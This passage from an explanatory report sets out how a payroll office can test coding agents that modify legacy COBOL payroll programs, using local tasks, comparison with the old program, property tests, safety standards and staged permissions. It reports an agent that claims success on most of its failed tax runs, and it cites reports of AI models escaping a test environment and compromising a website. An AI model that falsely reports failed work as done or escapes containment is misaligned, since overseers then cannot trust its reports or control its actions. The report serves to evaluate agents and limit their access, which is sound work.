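| Kind of change, and worst result of a mistake | Tasks | Correct runs | Tasks correct in all five runs | Wrong runs reported as done |
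|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report layouts: a confusing printout | 20 | 94 of 100 | 17 | 4 |
| Deductions: some employees paid wrongly | 25 | 105 of 125 | 16 | 15 |
| Year-end tax: wrong tax forms for everyone | 15 | 51 of 75 | 7 | 18 |

The agent was right in 83% of all runs, but it failed almost a third of the runs on year-end tax, where mistakes do the most damage. In 18 of those 24 failures, it reported success.

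NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The office needs the second, which is less certain. Its estimate of 68% accuracy on year-end tax changes is within about 10 points for these 15 tasks, but only within about 20 points for year-end changes in general.

The office should keep the agents' logs as well as the scores. The Princeton researchers had a language model check logs against a list of rules and rate how serious each violation was. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores had not revealed. People should check a random sample of any automatic grading, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises.

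A careful local test can be better than many published ones. Of the 672 coding benchmarks that Cao and colleagues surveyed, 66.1% ran each model only once, and 85.0% didn't use checks, such as measuring how much of the code their tests reached, to ensure reliable grading. Cao and colleagues also provide a 55-item checklist for building benchmarks.

### Comparing the old and new programs

Many COBOL programs have no existing tests, but the old program can often be used to determine the correct output. Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used this method in *RepoMod-Bench* to grade agents that translated 21 open-source programs into other languages. They kept only tests that worked through a program's command line or web interface, so the same tests could run on both versions. The original program had to pass every test before they graded any translation. At least 95% of each agent's translations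 compiled, but the agents' average pass rates on the tests were only 30% to 48%. The models date from late 2025.

The method also works when a program's behavior is supposed to change, as long as someone can say exactly which outputs should differ. Suppose the parking charge at site 07 rises from $20 to $25 per pay period, and an agent edits the deduction program, which processes 5,000 employees.

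The office first runs the old program twice on the same data. The two outputs should match except in fields such as the run time, which the office ignores when comparing outputs. Because the program also updates each employee's total for the year, the office restores the data before every run. It then runs the agent's version and compares its output with the old program's, field by field.

| Employees | Number | Expected change in net pay | Actual change |
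|---|---|---|---|
| Site 07, with parking | 400 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Site 07, without parking | 150 | $0 | $0 |
| Site 17, with parking | 9 | $0 | −$5 |
| Everyone else | 4,441 | $0 | $0 |

The agent's version checked only the last digit of the site code, so it also charged nine people at site 17. A test of one employee at site 07 would have passed. The comparison finds the error even if no one thought of site 17, because it checks every employee who should not have been affected.

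A comparison that finds no discrepancies can still miss faults, because the test file may not include rare cases. If an employee changes sites in the middle of a pay period once in 20,000 records, a file of 5,000 has a 78% chance of containing no such case. The office can add files from other months, especially December, and invent records for rare cases. It should replace names and account numbers in real data but keep the field lengths and number formats, or the test may miss the formatting faults that break legacy systems.

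The comparison also can't reveal faults that both versions share. If the old program drops the first digit of $12,345.67, a new version that does the same will match it. If the new version fixes the fault, the outputs will differ, and a person has to decide which is right. The comparison covers only the outputs someone thought to collect, so if nobody collected emails, it would miss one that the new version sends twice.

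### Properties and expert review

Property testing requires no old program. Testers write down rules that every correct output must obey, and a tool generates many inputs to look for violations. For payroll, each employee's gross pay minus deductions must equal net pay, and the payments must add up to the amount in the ledger. Sorting the input file differently must not change anyone's pay. For a water pump, one rule is that the pump must never run when the last valid reading is more than a second old.

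The first payroll rule would catch the dropped digit that the comparison missed, if the gross pay field was wide enough. But it would miss the site 17 error, because a wrong deduction still produces a net pay that adds up. The two methods therefore work well together.

When nobody can state the right answer in advance, experts can review a random sample of the agent's changes. The sample has to be random because reading only suspicious-looking changes wouldn't show how common faults are. Reviewers should not know which changes came from an agent, and planting known faults among the changes can show how many they catch. If they find real faults in 6 of 60 changes (10%) and catch 7 of 10 planted faults, the true rate is probably about 14% (0.10 ÷ 0.7). This assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, but the agent's may be harder to spot because its code often looks reasonable.

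### What safety standards require

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices already have to collect evidence about code, whoever writes it. Their standards require more evidence when a failure could do more harm, and the office sorted its tasks the same way.

| Standard | Field | Levels | Example of a stricter demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Cars | A to D, with D the strictest | Stronger test methods at higher levels |
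| DO-178C (2011) | Aircraft | A (catastrophic failure) to E (no safety effect) | At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Medical software | A (no injury) to C (death or serious injury) | Testing or reviewing each unit of code from class B; a detailed design for each unit in class C |

The level A rule would help with the pump. Its firmware might contain the decision "stop if the reading is invalid or more than a second old." One test with a normal reading and one with an invalid reading would cover both outcomes but not test the time limit. Level A requires a third test, in which only the reading's age causes the stop. If the agent omitted the time limit, there would be no condition to cover, so DO-178C also requires tests based on the written requirements.

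These editions all predate coding agents and set no separate rules for AI-written code, but their rules on tools still matter. Under DO-178C, if a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, the team must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable. ISO 26262 takes a similar approach. An agent can therefore write code without being qualified, as long as the code goes through every normal check. A team that let the agent replace the reviews would have to qualify it, which would be hard for a model whose answers vary from run to run.

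MISRA, a consortium that began in the car industry, publishes rules for safer C. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* lists some of them, including bans on undefined behavior and on code that can never run. An overflow check that a compiler may delete would break the ban on undefined behavior. Teams may depart from a rule for good reason, but MISRA (2021) says a claim of compliance is credible only if they follow a disciplined development process. Clean output from a rule checker is therefore not enough to support that claim.

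MISRA is less clear about AI-written code. MISRA (2025) says that teams can apply similar criteria to automatically generated and handwritten code, because generated code can also have undefined behavior. It also notes that ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing, in which a team runs the original control diagram and the code generated from it on the same test cases and compares the results. But this guidance concerns tools that translate such diagrams into code, and it doesn't mention language models.

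Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools, says MISRA relaxes some advisory rules for code generated from diagrams but holds code from language models to the same standard as human code. The MISRA guidance on diagrams doesn't state this, but it is a sensible reading. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* describes autogenerated code as "never read or modified by a human." Some agents' code now fits that description too, but the leniency was justified by a predictable translation from a diagram that engineers had already tested, which agents' code lacks.

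### What official guidance says about other software

Official guidance warns against applying benchmark scores too broadly but offers little help in estimating performance on software the benchmarks don't cover. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 for organizations that test language models and agents. According to Smith, the draft tells evaluators to report their uncertainty and not to generalize beyond a benchmark's intended scope. It also says that benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with answers that a program can check.

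Even NIST's broader measure of accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. NIST considers it an open question whether evaluations generalize to other domains and real-world settings. Under the international guidance, evaluators should match real conditions as far as practical, but the guidance doesn't cover agent evaluations or how to build your own test.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to what the payroll office needs. This August draft describes a four-stage method for organizations to design assessments of AI systems, including agents, around their own goals. Because the framework is for all kinds of AI, the office would still have to work out how to rebuild an old COBOL program or obtain an oracle.

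### Costs and objections

People's time is the main cost. If an engineer needs eight hours to rebuild each of the 60 tasks and write its tests, the total is 480 hours, or $48,000 at $100 an hour. The 300 runs cost $1,500 at $5 each. A small company might start with 15 tasks from its most dangerous group.

This split also helps with the objection that models change every few weeks, because the office can rerun its tasks on a new model for another $1,500. It should do so even if the new model has a better general score, because in the Princeton University researchers' tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly.

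If the office adjusts its instructions until the agent passes all 60 tasks, the score will no longer predict how well the agent will do on new work. NIST's August draft contains a similar warning about benchmarks in general, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The office can hold back some tasks until it has settled on its instructions, and add tasks based on recent changes every few months.

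A small sample is a more serious limitation. Sixty tasks can show that an agent often fails at year-end tax, but they can't rule out a disaster that happens once in a thousand changes. Sampling completed changes also leaves out the requests that programmers gave up on, which may be the hardest.

Outsiders cannot check or compare the results of private tests. The office can partly make up for this by also running a public benchmark in the same scaffold, to see whether its setup is unusually weak. Several organizations could also give their tasks to a trusted tester. NIST started a program of this kind in 2026 to test models on data they have not seen, but it will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

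Letting the same model write both the code and the tests would save money, but it could hide misunderstandings. Suppose a request says to stop parking charges for employees "on leave," and the model wrongly treats this as unpaid leave only. Its code will pass its tests because both contain the same mistake. A second model might make that mistake too. An agent can still turn test cases into code, as long as the expected results come from the old program, a written rule or a person who knows the payroll.

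### Permissions before evidence

Until the office has local test results, it can limit what the agent may do. At first, the agent might only read code and suggest changes. It could then edit programs in a test copy, with a person reviewing every change, and later put low-risk changes into use without review. The office could always require a person to release payments.

The alternative to limiting the agent and reviewing its changes is to rely on general benchmark scores, which are free and often cover hundreds of tasks. Limits slow the work down, and reviewers who approve one good change after another may stop reading closely. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

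Suppose a review costs $150 and catches 70% of faults. It pays for itself when the failure rate is above $150 ÷ (0.7 × cost of a fault).

| Kind of change | Cost of a fault | Review pays above a failure rate of | Failure rate in the office's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report layouts | $1,000 | 21% | 6% |
| Deductions | $5,000 | 4.3% | 16% |
| Year-end tax | $50,000 | 0.43% | 32% |

For report layouts, a good general score would have led to the right decision, which was to skip reviews, since they would waste about $108 per change. For deductions, an office that trusted a general score of 97% would drop the reviews and expect to lose $150 per change (3% of $5,000). At the measured failure rate, it would lose an average of $800 per change, compared with $390 if it kept the reviews. For year-end tax, the office should keep reviewing whatever the general score is, because the agent would need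 about 700 correct changes in a row to justify stopping.

The Princeton University researchers similarly say that 90% accuracy may be good enough for an agent that works with a person, but not for one that works alone. General scores are still useful for deciding which two or three models to test locally.

The office should enforce its limits by giving the agent an account with no access to the payment system, because the agent may not follow an instruction alone. Even a test environment can fail to contain an agent. PYMNTS mentions reports from 2026 that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In April, NIST (2026) said it was exploring ways to identify agents and authorize their access and actions, and that it would later provide practical guidelines.

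Each permission should apply only to the model, scaffold and kind of change that the office tested. When the vendor replaces the model, the agent goes back to supervised work until it passes the same tasks again.
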